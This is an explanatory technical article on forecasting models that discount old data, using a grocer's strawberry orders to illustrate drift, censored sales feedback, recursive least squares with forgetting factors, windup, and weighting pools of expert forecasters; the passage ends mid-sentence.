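# Forecasting models that discount old data: how they adapt to change and miss their own effects

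## Changing patterns, forgetting, and forecasts that affect their own target

A forecasting model is a rule that turns what someone knows now into an estimate of what will happen next. Its builder fits the rule to past records by finding the settings that would have produced the smallest errors. Many methods give every past record the same weight. Others give recent records more weight, so that the rule can drop a pattern that has stopped working and pick up its replacement. Exponential smoothing, the best-known method of this kind, goes back to work by Brown and Holt in the 1950s and is still among the most widely used techniques in business forecasting, according to *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado, 2024). Such models face a further difficulty when people act on the forecasts, because their actions can change the records the model learns from next.

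A grocer might use a model to forecast each evening how many punnets of strawberries customers will want the next day, and order stock accordingly. The model learns the relation between inputs, such as the weekday, the weather, the price and any promotion, and an outcome, the number of punnets. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports regularities of this kind in three months of records from 898 fresh-food stores in 18 Chinese cities. Weekday demand peaked at nine in the morning and four in the afternoon, a typical promotion multiplied sales by 1.43, and vegetable demand was 11% higher with rain. A fitted model contains regularities like these but not the reasons they hold, so nothing in it indicates when those reasons disappear.

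### Regimes, breaks and drift

Builders usually train a model once on a fixed set of data, then use it on the assumption that new data will look much the same. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that this assumption fails in nearly every real application, as users change their behaviour, sensors wear out and new categories appear. For the grocer, the cause might be a supermarket opening across the road or a block of student flats emptying in June.

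A *regime* is a period in which the relation between the model's inputs and the quantity it predicts stays roughly the same. A *break* is a sudden change from one regime to another, as on the morning the supermarket opens. *Drift* is any change over time in the data or in that relation, sudden or gradual, so a break is one form of drift.

Gradual drift is harder to notice than a break, since no single day looks odd. If the neighbourhood slowly loses its taste for strawberries, each week's sales sit within the normal scatter of the week before. Other changes come back. Strawberry demand in December differs from demand in June, and next June will resemble this one. Cabrera Martin and colleagues give the example of fraud that spikes around Black Friday every year; Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, use public transport, where weekday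 and weekend travel alternate. Returning change matters for a model that discounts old data, because by the time the old pattern returns the model may have discarded what it knew about it. (Some authors separate "incremental" from "gradual" drift. The definitions overlap so much that Gower-Winter and colleagues treat them as one.)

A change in a model's inputs is different from a change in the relation between those inputs and the outcome. In a wet spring the grocer sees more rainy days than usual, but if customers respond to rain as they always did, the rule for rainy days is still right. If the supermarket across the road now has covered parking, however, rain may send customers there, and the same forecast of rain should lead to a smaller order. Cabrera Martin and colleagues call the first kind of change data drift and the second concept drift; they are also commonly called "covariate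 shift" and "concept shift". A change in the inputs causes errors mainly in conditions for which the model has few examples, and old records of similar conditions remain useful. The main argument for discounting old records is that after the relation changes, they describe how customers used to respond, so a model that gives them full weight will be wrong even on familiar days.

### Forgetting and retraining

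The *forgetting factor*, written λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of each past observation at every new step. With λ = 0.9, today's record counts fully, yesterday's counts nine tenths as much, and the weights continue downward:

| Age of the record in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

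*Memory length* is 1/(1−λ), roughly the number of recent observations that the model relies on. For λ = 0.9 it is 10, the figure that *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) also gives. At that value, the ten latest observations carry only about 65% of the total weight, and older ones carry the rest. *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (2025) identifies this as a weakness, because every past observation keeps some influence forever, which can slow the adjustment to an abrupt change. It proposes dropping observations completely beyond a certain age. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) puts typical values of λ between 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to memory lengths of 20 to 100, and recommends a constant λ for systems that change slowly.

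The *gain*, written g, is the share of each new surprise that enters the estimate, and it equals 1−λ. Suppose the grocer forecasts 50 punnets and customers want 60. With a gain of 0.1, the next forecast rises by one tenth of the surprise of 10, to 51. If the gain is constant, the model keeps discounting old data however much it has accumulated. With a plain average, each new record moves the estimate by about a hundredth of the surprise after 100 days and a thousandth after 1,000, so a shop that averaged years of good records would be the slowest to adjust to the supermarket. Choosing λ means balancing how quickly the forecast adapts against how much it reacts to noise.

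*Retraining* means fitting the model again on newer data and putting the new version into use. It is separate from forgetting, and a grocer can do either without the other. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten retail forecasting methods on two large collections of sales data, with schedules that ranged from weekly retraining to none during a test year. Each new fit used the whole history up to that date, so no old data was dropped. For most methods, the accuracy of the central forecast deteriorated by less than 5% even with no retraining, although on the daily data the estimates of uncertainty got worse as retraining became rarer. Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand in both collections, so it should not be taken as advice for a shop that has just gained a new competitor.

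### How an empty shelf enters the next forecast

So far the grocer's customers have changed for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. *External change* is change in the data that would have happened without the model. For example, people might go off strawberries whatever the forecast was. *Self-caused change* is change in the data that the model's own forecasts produce, through the people or systems that act on them. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call these exogenous and endogenous shifts. Gower-Winter and colleagues call them intrinsic and performative drift, and *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) also distinguishes the two by whether the drift depends on the model.

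A shop's forecasts can affect the data used for later forecasts, because the till records sales rather than demand. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, describe recorded sales as the smaller of demand and stock. If four punnets sell and one is left, demand was four, but if none are left, demand was at least four. Statisticians call the second kind of record censored, and Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) base their whole analysis on this lower bound in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*. Wang and colleagues describe a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning after selling 100, when it would have sold 200 with enough stock. A model that treats the 100 as total demand forecasts too little, so the store orders too little and runs out again.

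Suppose customers want 80 punnets on half of all days and 120 on the other half, an average of 100, and this pattern never changes. The model starts with a correct forecast of 100 and a gain of 0.1, and the grocer orders exactly the forecast. On a slow day the grocer sells 80, and the forecast falls by a tenth of the gap between it and sales. On a busy day customers want 120, but the grocer sells out, so recorded sales equal the forecast and the forecast stays the same. The forecast can therefore fall but never rise. It drops to about 87 after 20 days, about half of them slow, and to about 81 after 60. With λ = 0.99 it would still be about 95 after 60 days, so a longer memory slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

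*Feedback strength*, written β, is how far the average outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. If the outcome is recorded sales, β is one half while the forecast lies between 80 and 120, because an extra punnet on the shelf sells only on busy days, which are half of all days. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it fits the data that its own use produces; the literature calls such a model "performatively stable". A forecast of 80 is a stable point, since the shop then sells 80 punnets every day and retraining on those sales gives 80 again. A stable point is not necessarily a good forecast, and this one leaves demand for 40 punnets unmet on every busy day.

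Airlines encountered this problem early. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed airlines that use past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for high fares. Some passengers who would have paid more buy cheap tickets instead, so high-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its estimate of high-fare demand and releases still more cheap seats. They called this the spiral-down effect.

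Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily orders in which exponential smoothing set the stock level, with an extra margin meant to satisfy all demand on 80% of days. The shop met this goal on only 50.9% of days. It lost 3,522 units of sales, compared with 639 for a version of the same method that treated sales on a sold-out day as a lower bound on demand. With a target of 99%, the ordinary method reached 97.4%, since a shop that almost never runs out records nearly all of its true demand. Pedregal and colleagues ran a similar test using real hobby-goods sales from Walmart stores in Wisconsin as the true demand. With a target of 70%, there was enough stock for about five weeks. Then the shop sold out after one bad forecast, and the smoothing model never recovered.

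In these simulations nobody intervenes, and Pedregal and Trapero concede that any real inventory manager would overrule the model before things went so far. The figures from actual shops are milder. Wang and colleagues found that one forecasting model trained on raw sales ran 7.37% too low when they tested it on periods without stockouts, and 11.46% too low for the best-selling items. Estimating the hidden demand first removed most of that bias. They measured how much a censored record distorts a forecast after one round of training, but not how far the distortion would build up over repeated orders.

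In the strawberry case, the forecast changes the record but not how many strawberries customers want. In other cases, a forecast can change the outcome itself. Fybish and Susnjak describe a self-fulfilling loop in which a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments help cause the default. A loop can also be self-negating. When a hospital model flags a patient as likely to return after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return, making a good forecast look like a false alarm.

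### What accuracy figures leave out

Once the grocer's forecast has fallen to 80, recorded sales are also 80 every day, so the error is zero. *Coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's stated ranges, looks just as good. If the model states a range of 70 to 90, recorded sales always fall within it, although true demand does so on only half of all days. The forecasts, sales records and both measures would be identical if customers had simply lost interest and demand really was 80. Ordinary accuracy measures compare forecasts with records, so they cannot show what produced the records. Drift detectors, which raise an alarm when data change, have the same limitation. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that standard detectors cannot separate drift that a model causes from drift that it does not, and that both can be present at once.

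Collecting more of the same records does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe an item with daily demand of either zero or one. On 20% of days it was in stock and nobody wanted it, on 20% it was in stock and sold, and on 60% the shelf was empty. If demand on the hidden days may differ substantially from demand on the visible ones, the share of days without demand could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and the two ends of that range call for opposite stocking decisions. Even unlimited data in the same proportions would not narrow the range. Kumar and Mouchtaki studied a retailer whose past orders were all below the highest possible demand, and found that a standard correction for censoring stopped improving after a few tens of observations. Deliberately replacing one observation in 50 with an order large enough to reveal demand in full cut the worst-case excess cost by about 23.5%,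 and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

Anyone building such a model, or deciding whether to rely on one, needs to know whether it adapts in time when the pattern changes, whether its forecasts affect what it is trying to predict, and how far its stated accuracy can be trusted. The grocer has to consider these questions together. Suppose demand jumps to 150 punnets a day because the supermarket across the road has closed. If the grocer still orders exactly what the model forecasts, the till records 80 sales and the shelf ends up empty, just as on the day before, and no choice of λ will raise the forecast.

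## Setting how quickly the model forgets

If the grocer now stocks more strawberries than customers will buy, the till records all of the demand and the choice of λ matters again. For a simple average, we can calculate the best value. A model with several inputs can also lose its estimate of an input's effect once that input stops varying.

### Recursive least squares

The grocer's forecast so far has been a running average of one quantity. Least squares extends the idea to several inputs by choosing the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. For day t, write yₜ for the outcome, xₜ for the list of n inputs, and θ for the list of n coefficients, one per input. The forecast is xₜᵀθ, which means that the computer multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results. Exponentially weighted least squares chooses the θ that minimises

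J(θ) = Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)²

where the sum runs over all days i from 1 to t. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, add a term that pulls the answer towards an initial guess. The weight of that term also shrinks by λ at every step, so it matters mainly at the start, when there are too few records to determine n coefficients.

Setting the derivative of J to zero gives Aₜθₜ = bₜ, where θₜ is the best choice on day t and

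Aₜ = Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱ xᵢxᵢᵀ, bₜ = Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱ xᵢyᵢ.

Aₜ, the *information matrix*, is a table of n rows and n columns that measures how much the inputs have varied, separately and together. The list bₜ measures how they have moved with the outcome. When a new record arrives, the computer need not go back over the old ones. It multiplies both sums by λ and adds one term to each:

Aₜ = λAₜ₋₁ + xₜxₜᵀ, bₜ = λbₜ₋₁ + xₜyₜ.

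Yesterday's solution satisfied Aₜ₋₁θₜ₋₁ = bₜ₋₁. Putting that into the formula for bₜ, and replacing λAₜ₋₁ with Aₜ − xₜxₜᵀ, gives the step-by-step form, *recursive least squares*:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Pₜxₜ(yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ₋₁).

The bracket is the surprise. Pₜ is the inverse of Aₜ. Engineers call it the covariance matrix, and large entries mean that the data have left the coefficients uncertain. The product Pₜxₜ is a list of gains, one for each coefficient. Inverting a large matrix every day would be slow, so the usual program updates P directly:

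Pₜ = (1/λ) [Pₜ₋₁ − Pₜ₋₁xₜxₜᵀPₜ₋₁ / (λ + xₜᵀPₜ₋₁xₜ)].

If the only input is a constant 1, A settles at 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1−λ), which is the memory length. P settles at 1−λ, and the update becomes the running average with gain g.

With two inputs, the method also determines which coefficients to adjust after a surprise. Suppose the model has a constant, with a coefficient of 100 punnets, and a marker for promotion days, with a coefficient of 43. The shop has run promotions on a quarter of days, and λ is 0.98. If customers want 10 more punnets than forecast on an ordinary day, the first coefficient rises by 0.26 and the second falls by 0.26, which leaves the promotion-day forecast at 143. If the same surprise comes on a promotion day, the first coefficient does not change and the second rises by 0.75. This rise is nearly three times as large as the ordinary-day adjustment because the memory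 holds a third as many promotion days as ordinary ones.

The main alternative is a sliding window, which gives the latest N records equal weight and drops everything older. A 19-day window is exactly as noisy as an exponential average with λ = 0.9, and if demand climbs by one punnet a day, both trail it by nine punnets. After a sudden, lasting shift in demand, the exponential average removes half of the error in 7 days, while the window takes 10. But after 19 days the window has removed all of the error, while the exponential average still has 14% left. A window also requires storing the last N records, and its forecast can jump when an unusual day drops out.

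### Noise against lag

The cost of a short memory is easiest to calculate for a single average that the model observes with random noise of variance σ². The estimate is (1−λ) times the sum of past observations, each with weight λⁱ for an age of i steps. If the true average never moves and the noise is independent from day to day, the variance of the estimate is

(1−λ)²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …)σ² = σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ).

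A model with a long memory adjusts slowly after a jump. Each update multiplies the remaining error by λ, so a fraction λᵏ of the initial error remains after k steps.

| λ | Memory length | Variance of the estimate, as a share of σ² | Typical error if σ is 10 punnets | Steps to halve the error after a jump | Steps until a tenth remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.053 | 2.3 | 7 | 22 |
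| 0.95 | 20 | 0.026 | 1.6 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 69 | 229 |

If the new supermarket cuts demand from 100 punnets to 60, a grocer using λ = 0.99 is still ordering 80 ten weeks later. With λ = 0.9, the order falls to 80 within a week, but it also varies by two or three punnets in a year when underlying demand is steady.

For slow drift there is a best gain. Let the true average move each day by a random step with standard deviation q, and let V be the variance of the model's error. An update with gain g keeps a share 1−g of the old error and of the latest step, and lets in a share g of the noise. Once V has settled,

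V = (1−g)²(V + q²) + g²σ².

When g is small, this simplifies to V ≈ gσ²/2 + q²/(2g). The first term is the error from noise, which grows with the gain, and the second is the error from lag, which shrinks as the gain rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at g = q/σ. If daily demand scatters by 10 punnets around an average that wanders by half a punnet a day, the best gain is about 0.05, so λ is 0.95 and the memory is 20 days. (Solving the full equation gives 0.049.) The typical error is then 2.2 punnets, compared with 2.5 for λ = 0.9 and 3.6 for λ = 0.99.

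In this simple case, a gain of half or twice the best value raises the error variance by only about a quarter. But Goel and colleagues warn that recursive least squares is often extremely sensitive to λ in practice, and that engineers find suitable values, typically between 0.99 and 0.9999, by trial and error. One reason is that a seemingly small change in λ, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the memory ten times as long. The number of coefficients also matters, because the noise in the forecast grows roughly in proportion to it. A model with ten coefficients therefore needs a much longer memory than a plain average to be equally steady.

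Builders seldom know q, so they usually try several values of λ on data they have set aside. Huang and Pinson (2026) did this in *QueryMarket* for a model that forecasts a solar site's output 15 minutes ahead, where the forecaster must pay for each reading the model learns from. They started the model on the first 5% of the data, chose the λ that gave the largest reduction in error per pound spent on the next 10%, and tested on the rest. The chosen values ran from 0.995 to 0.999, equivalent to a memory of 200 to 1,000 daytime readings, and differed between purchasing rules at the same site. The best λ therefore depends on which records the model receives as well as on how fast the world changes.

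A λ chosen in this way suits the kind of change that happened during the tuning period. If the relation was stable for those few weeks, tuning favours a long memory, and the model will adapt slowly after the next break. The formula g = q/σ has a similar weakness because it assumes that the average moves by steps of similar size every day. Where long calm alternates with sudden breaks, any constant λ makes the model forget too quickly during the calm and too slowly after a break, which is one reason for running models with different memory lengths together. A government that keeps re-estimating its model of inflation with a constant gain faces the same compromise.

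### What a short memory leaves out

A memory of 100 days may contain no crisis. If events such as food scares or port closures upset strawberry sales at random, about once in 1,000 days, then about 90% of 100-day periods contain none. With λ = 0.99, a record from three years ago has a weight of about 0.00002, which is effectively zero.

The model discounts a rare event that could return next month as fast as a habit that customers have dropped for good. A grocer who judges the model by its recent errors will see only errors from calm days, and may conclude that demand never strays far from the forecast. Tuning λ more carefully doesn't help, because the data used for tuning probably contain no crisis either. The grocer would do better to keep separate records of past crises and test each new version of the model on them.

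### Windup

Rare events are missing from a short memory because they seldom happen. A model can also lose information about something ordinary if the shop stops doing it. Suppose the grocer gives up promotions. Each new record then adds information only about ordinary days, but the update still multiplies all the stored information by λ. With λ = 0.98, the information about promotions shrinks by 2% a day. P is the inverse of that information, so the model's uncertainty about promotions grows by a factor of 1/0.98 a day, or about 24,000-fold in 500 days.

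During the pause, the promotion coefficient stays at 43 because surprises on days without promotions don't affect it, and the daily forecasts are as good as before. The problem appears on the first promotion day after the pause. Before the pause, the model added about 7.5% of a promotion-day surprise to its estimate of the coefficient. After 100 days without promotions it adds 38%, and after 500 days it adds 99.95%. If a wedding party unexpectedly buys 60 punnets on the first promotion day after a 500-day pause, the model adds nearly 60 punnets to its estimate of a promotion's effect.

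Engineers call this failure *windup*. According to Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, it happens because exponential forgetting discounts old information uniformly, while new data replace only part of it. Over 500 steps, uncertainty grows about 150-fold at λ = 0.99 but only 1.6-fold at λ = 0.999. Fear of windup has therefore been a traditional reason for keeping λ close to 1, according to Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*.

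New data can fail to replace information about a combination of coefficients as well as about a single one. If the grocer puts a poster in the window on every promotion day and on no other day, the records determine the sum of the two coefficients well but not their difference, so they don't show how much of the combined effect is due to each. Sums and differences of this kind are *directions* in the space of coefficients. Inputs are *persistently exciting* if they keep supplying information in every direction. Formally, there must be a number of steps N and a positive amount α such that, for every direction v of length one, the sum of (xᵢᵀv)² over any N consecutive records is at least α. The inputs have to keep varying because forgetting erases the information from earlier variation, however large it was.

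Goel and colleagues show that estimates can diverge even when the data contain no noise. They fitted a model with ten coefficients to a simulated system whose input was the sum of three sine waves. Each wave supplies information in two directions, so four directions received none. With λ = 0.999, the uncertainty in those four directions grew until rounding errors made the estimates diverge. They also proved that, for a fixed relation and exact arithmetic, the prediction error shrinks to zero whether or not the inputs are persistently exciting, so a small error doesn't show that the coefficients are right. A better warning sign is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of P, which compares the model's uncertainty in its worst-known and best-known directions. If that ratio keeps climbing, some direction is receiving no data.

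Missing outcomes have the same effect as constant inputs. In Huang and Pinson's model, the information shrinks by a factor of λ at every step, even when the forecaster buys no reading. As uncertainty grows, their purchasing rule raises the estimated value of the next reading, so the forecaster bids more for it.

### How steady control leads to bursts

Windup does most harm when someone acts on the estimates. The grocer's cold store shows why. Suppose a controller tries to hold the store at a target temperature, and that

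next deviation = a × present deviation + correction + disturbance

where a is the share of a deviation that persists from one step to the next. The controller estimates a by recursive least squares and sets the correction to minus its estimate times the present deviation. If the estimate is right, the deviation is gone at the next step, apart from any new disturbance. If it is wrong, the deviation gets multiplied by the size of the mistake, so it dies away when the estimate is within 1 of the truth and grows when it is further off.

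The only evidence about a comes from deviations, and each one adds its square to the stored information. A controller that works well removes the deviations, so it also removes the data it needs to keep working well. Suppose a is 0.9, λ is 0.98, and P starts at 0.02, its level when deviations of one degree were common. After 500 steps at the target, P has reached about 490. Now the store is 0.05 degrees too warm, and someone leaves the door open, which adds half a degree. Because the update uses this extra warmth to estimate a, the estimate jumps from 0.9 to 6.4. At the next step the controller overcools the store to 2.8 degrees below target. With P at its old level of 0.02, the open door would have moved the estimate by about 0.0005.

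The swing provides a lot of information, so one more update brings the estimate back to about 1.0, and the deviation shrinks to 0.3 degrees. Once the store settles down, the information begins to decay again, and another burst becomes possible. Engineers call this pattern *bursting*. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) cites work on it from as early as 1977 and explains it with a system almost as simple as the cold store. According to the review, bursts can occur in any dynamic system where estimation and control run at the same time.

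Bursting is a form of self-caused change in which using the model changes the inputs it receives but not the relation it estimates. The direct fix is to vary the inputs on purpose, for example by moving the temperature half a degree up and down on a schedule or by running an occasional promotion. Like the deliberately large orders that Kumar and Mouchtaki analysed, this variation worsens short-term results but makes up for it by improving later estimates.

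### Forgetting only what new data replace

Where nobody can vary the inputs, the builder can change the way the model forgets. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, put ten versions of the method into one form,

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ − Fₜ + xₜxₜᵀ,

where Fₜ is whatever the version removes from the stored information before adding the new record. The aim, which they trace to a proposal from 1988, is to keep P between two limits. An upper limit on P prevents windup. A lower limit keeps the model from becoming so sure of itself that it can no longer adapt.

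| Method | What it removes at each step | What happens to information about an input that stops varying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant λ | The same share in every direction | It falls towards zero | Windup |
| Variable rate | A share that changes over time but is equal in every direction | It depends on the rule that sets the rate | Active and quiet directions get the same treatment |
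| Reset on a trigger | Nothing until the trigger, then P returns to a preset value | It stays until the trigger | Well-known coefficients become sensitive to noise too |
| Gradual reset | A share of the gap between the present information and a chosen floor | It falls to the floor and stops | Confidence still fades without any sign of change |
| Directional forgetting | A share only in directions where the new record has information | It stays | Slower adaptation, and estimates that may be out of date |

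A rule that stops forgetting when the data stop varying in one direction can keep the model from adapting in directions where they still vary. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) gives an example for a rule that ties the rate of forgetting to the direction with the least information. In the example, the data stop varying in one direction but keep varying in another. Information in the first direction stays low, so the rule keeps the rate of forgetting at zero. Information in the second direction then grows without limit, and the gain there falls towards zero. The rule prevents windup, but in the direction that still has data, the model becomes a plain average of all the data since forgetting stopped.

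Directional forgetting avoids both failures. Lai and Bernstein's 2024 method splits the information matrix into a part that the new record bears on and a part that it doesn't, and multiplies only the first part by λ. For one outcome at a time, the amount it removes is

Fₜ = (1−λ) Aₜ₋₁xₜxₜᵀAₜ₋₁ / (xₜᵀAₜ₋₁xₜ).

It also ignores inputs smaller than a threshold √ε, so that it doesn't treat noise as information. Lai and Bernstein proved that the largest uncertainty in P then never exceeds (1−λ)/ε or its starting value, whichever is higher, even if the inputs are not persistently exciting. In the cold store, with λ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, the ceiling would be 2 instead of 490. The deviation of 0.05 degrees would also fall below the threshold of 0.1, so the open door would not have changed the estimate. Because the method forgets only in directions with new data, they found that they could set λ lower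 than usual and follow fast changes more closely.

Shin and Lee object that directional methods generally converge more slowly than ordinary exponential forgetting, which matters when a controller needs quick estimates. Their method keeps the uniform λ and adds a small constant δ to the information about every coefficient at each step, so the information can't fall below δ/(1−λ). This is the gradual reset from the table with a specific floor.

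None of these methods supplies the missing evidence. When Goel and colleagues used their own version of directional forgetting on the ten-coefficient system, the estimates no longer diverged, but they still didn't reach the true values. The choice between holding old information and letting it fade to a floor depends on whether the old effects are likely to still hold. A directional method would keep the promotion effect of 43 punnets at full confidence for 500 days, which is right if customers respond as they always did but wrong if the supermarket has since taken the bargain hunters. With a gradual reset, the estimate stays at 43 but the confidence drops, so the next few promotions can correct it. For most shops that seems the safer default, provided the floor is high enough that one wedding party's purchase can't change the estimate much. A builder who knows that some coefficients change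 faster than others can also give each its own λ.

### When time weights make no difference

The argument so far depends on the memory holding more records than the model has coefficients. Many modern models are *overparameterised*, meaning that they have more adjustable coefficients than records to fit, and λ may have no effect on some of them. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*, from January 2026, gives a clear example. Its experiment used a simulated series in which each value depends on the previous one plus random noise. The model converted the previous seven values into between 2 and 16,384 artificial inputs, called random Fourier features, and used these to forecast the next value. It fitted only the latest 20 records at a time and made 10,000 updates, once with equal weights and once with λ = 0.9.

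With 16 features or fewer, average test errors with and without time weights differed by 1 to 5%. With 32 or more, the results were identical to every digit in the published tables. For example, the average error in both cases was 1.5744 at 32 features and 0.5420 at 16,384.

The reason is simple algebra. A model with more features than records can fit all 20 records exactly, so every error in the weighted sum is zero, and multiplying zeros by different weights changes nothing. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, a choice in which λ plays no part. (At exactly 20 features the average test errors were about 820 and 78,500. The calculation is so unstable there that the gap probably reflects rounding.)

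The rule that generated the series in this experiment never changed, so the model had no break to adapt to. The experiment compared only two values of λ, and the hard window of 20 records had already discarded everything older. The paper also forecast exchange rates and electricity use, but with equal weights throughout, so those tests don't show the effect of λ. Forgetting in those tests came from the window, which tuning set to 21 records for the overparameterised model on both data sets, while a competing method did best with 421 and 761. The paper argues that extra features let a model react more easily when a regime changes, but neither the simulated series nor the comparison of weights could test that.

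The algebra holds for any model that fits its records exactly and then chooses the smallest coefficients. It fails when something prevents an exact fit, such as a penalty on large coefficients, because the errors are then no longer zero and their weights affect the fit again. A very large model may fit its records exactly, so its builder can't assume that a lower λ will make it adapt faster, and may have to shorten the window instead. The builder can check whether λ matters by fitting the model with two very different values and comparing the forecasts.

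## Running several memory lengths at once and reusing old models

The best memory length depends on how fast the relation is changing, and that speed varies. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, corrected forecasts of French electricity demand with exponentially weighted least squares, then calculated which memory length would have given the smallest errors. It was about 1,000 days before the first COVID-19 lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,400 days afterwards. Calculating these lengths requires the outcomes, so a forecaster on the first day of lockdown has to guess one, or run many side by side and shift weight towards whichever does best.

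### Weighting a pool of forecasters

Researchers call each forecaster in a pool an *expert*, whether it is a person, a formula or a neural network. The pool's forecast is a weighted average of the experts' forecasts. After each outcome, the usual rule multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss measures the expert's latest error and η sets how strongly that error reduces the weight. The rule then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

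*Regret* is the pool's total loss minus the total loss of the best choice in hindsight. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) restates a bound for the case where that choice is a single expert for the whole period. For squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, regret is at most 2 ln n with n experts. With 1,000 experts, the limit is about 14, however many days pass.

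Regret is calculated with the outcomes held fixed, which is a problem when the forecast affects them. Suppose one expert forecasts 80 punnets of strawberries, another forecasts 120, and customers want 120. If the first has 90% of the weight, the grocer orders 84 and sells 84. Measured against those sales, the expert that forecast 120 has an error of 36 and the one that forecast 80 has an error of 4, so the pool gives even more weight to the expert that was wrong about demand.

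### Returning to an expert that did badly

Even when the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, the usual rule is slow to return to an expert after a long bad spell. Suppose the grocer's shop stands beside a block of student flats, and the pool contains 1,000 experts. One is best when the students are away and another in term time. Each day, before rescaling, the best expert keeps its weight and the others lose half of theirs. The records start with 20 days of holiday, followed by 100 days of term.

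By the end of term, the holiday expert's weight has been halved 100 times and the term expert's 20 times. When the students leave again, the holiday expert needs 80 good days to catch up, and the holiday will probably be over by then.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced a repair called *fixed share*. After the usual update, every expert gives up a small share α of its weight, and in the simplest version the pool divides the total equally among all n experts:

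new weight = (1−α) × updated weight + α/n.

No expert's weight can then fall below α/n. *Putting Bayes to sleep*, by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, compares this to a weak restart in every round. The restart treats an expert that has done well before the same as one that has always done badly.

Bousquet and Warmuth's method, *mixing past posteriors*, divides the weight that experts give up according to the experts' past posteriors, which are their weights just after each update. In the simplest version, each expert receives α times its average weight on all earlier days. By the end of term, the holiday expert's average is about a fifth, so with α = 0.01 it receives about 0.002 a day, compared with 0.00001 under fixed share.

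| Rule, with α = 0.01 where it applies | Weight of the holiday expert at the end of term | Days of the new holiday until it has more than half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Usual update only | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 81 |
| Fixed share | 0.00002 | 16 |
| Mixing past posteriors | 0.004 | 8 |

Bousquet and Warmuth tested the three rules on simulated data with 20,000 experts. Only three were ever the best, and the best expert changed every 200 rounds. The usual rule settled on the first one and kept favoring it after the changes. Fixed share recovered after every change but lost about the same amount each time, while mixing past posteriors lost less whenever an earlier expert returned. In another test, ten experts took turns being the best for three cycles. Fixed share did slightly better during the first cycle, when every change brought in a new expert, but mixing past posteriors did clearly better once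 the experts began to repeat.

The saving comes from having fewer candidates to search. It takes about 14 bits of information to pick one expert out of 20,000, but fewer than two to pick one out of three. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, give the lowest possible worst-case regret for a common type of loss as roughly

m log(N/m) + k log m + k log(T/k)

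for N experts, of which m are ever the best, and k switches in T rounds. The terms are the costs of identifying the useful few, choosing among them at each switch, and locating the switches. Bousquet and Warmuth's method comes within a factor of about two of this, apart from a small extra term.

Exploiting the return of old regimes is much harder when the candidates are all possible sets of d coefficients rather than a list. Assos and colleagues study this problem for a class of losses that includes squared error on bounded data. Ignoring logarithms, regret of order md + k is possible in principle, but the known method for achieving it tries a number of candidates that grows exponentially with d. The best fast methods relearn after every switch and have regret of order dk. Assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden patterns in random networks, Assos and colleagues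 proved that no fast method can reduce regret much below k√d, even when the regimes alternate between only two sets of coefficients. A builder who expects old regimes to return therefore has good reason to keep a short list of concrete models.

### MELO: correcting forecasts at many speeds

A pool with positive weights that add up to 1 can't produce a forecast outside the range of its experts' forecasts. If a lockdown makes every expert forecast too much electricity demand, every weighted average of their forecasts is also too high. Wang, Goude and Yao's method, MELO, overcomes this limit by adding corrected forecasts to the pool.

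Wang, Goude and Yao start with seven base forecasters, which they trained once on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left unchanged. One repeats yesterday's demand. The others are a linear regression, an additive model, two collections of decision trees and two neural networks, all fitted to past demand, temperature and the calendar.

The next layer consists of 16 corrections. Each is a recursive least squares model whose inputs are the seven base forecasts and a constant. The constant lets a correction lower every forecast by the same amount, and the coefficients can give a base forecaster negative weight. Fifteen corrections use forgetting factors from 0.95 to 0.9998, so their memory lengths run from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times the one before. The sixteenth weights all past data equally.

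A weighting rule called MLpol then combines all 23 forecasts. After each day it adds to expert j's score

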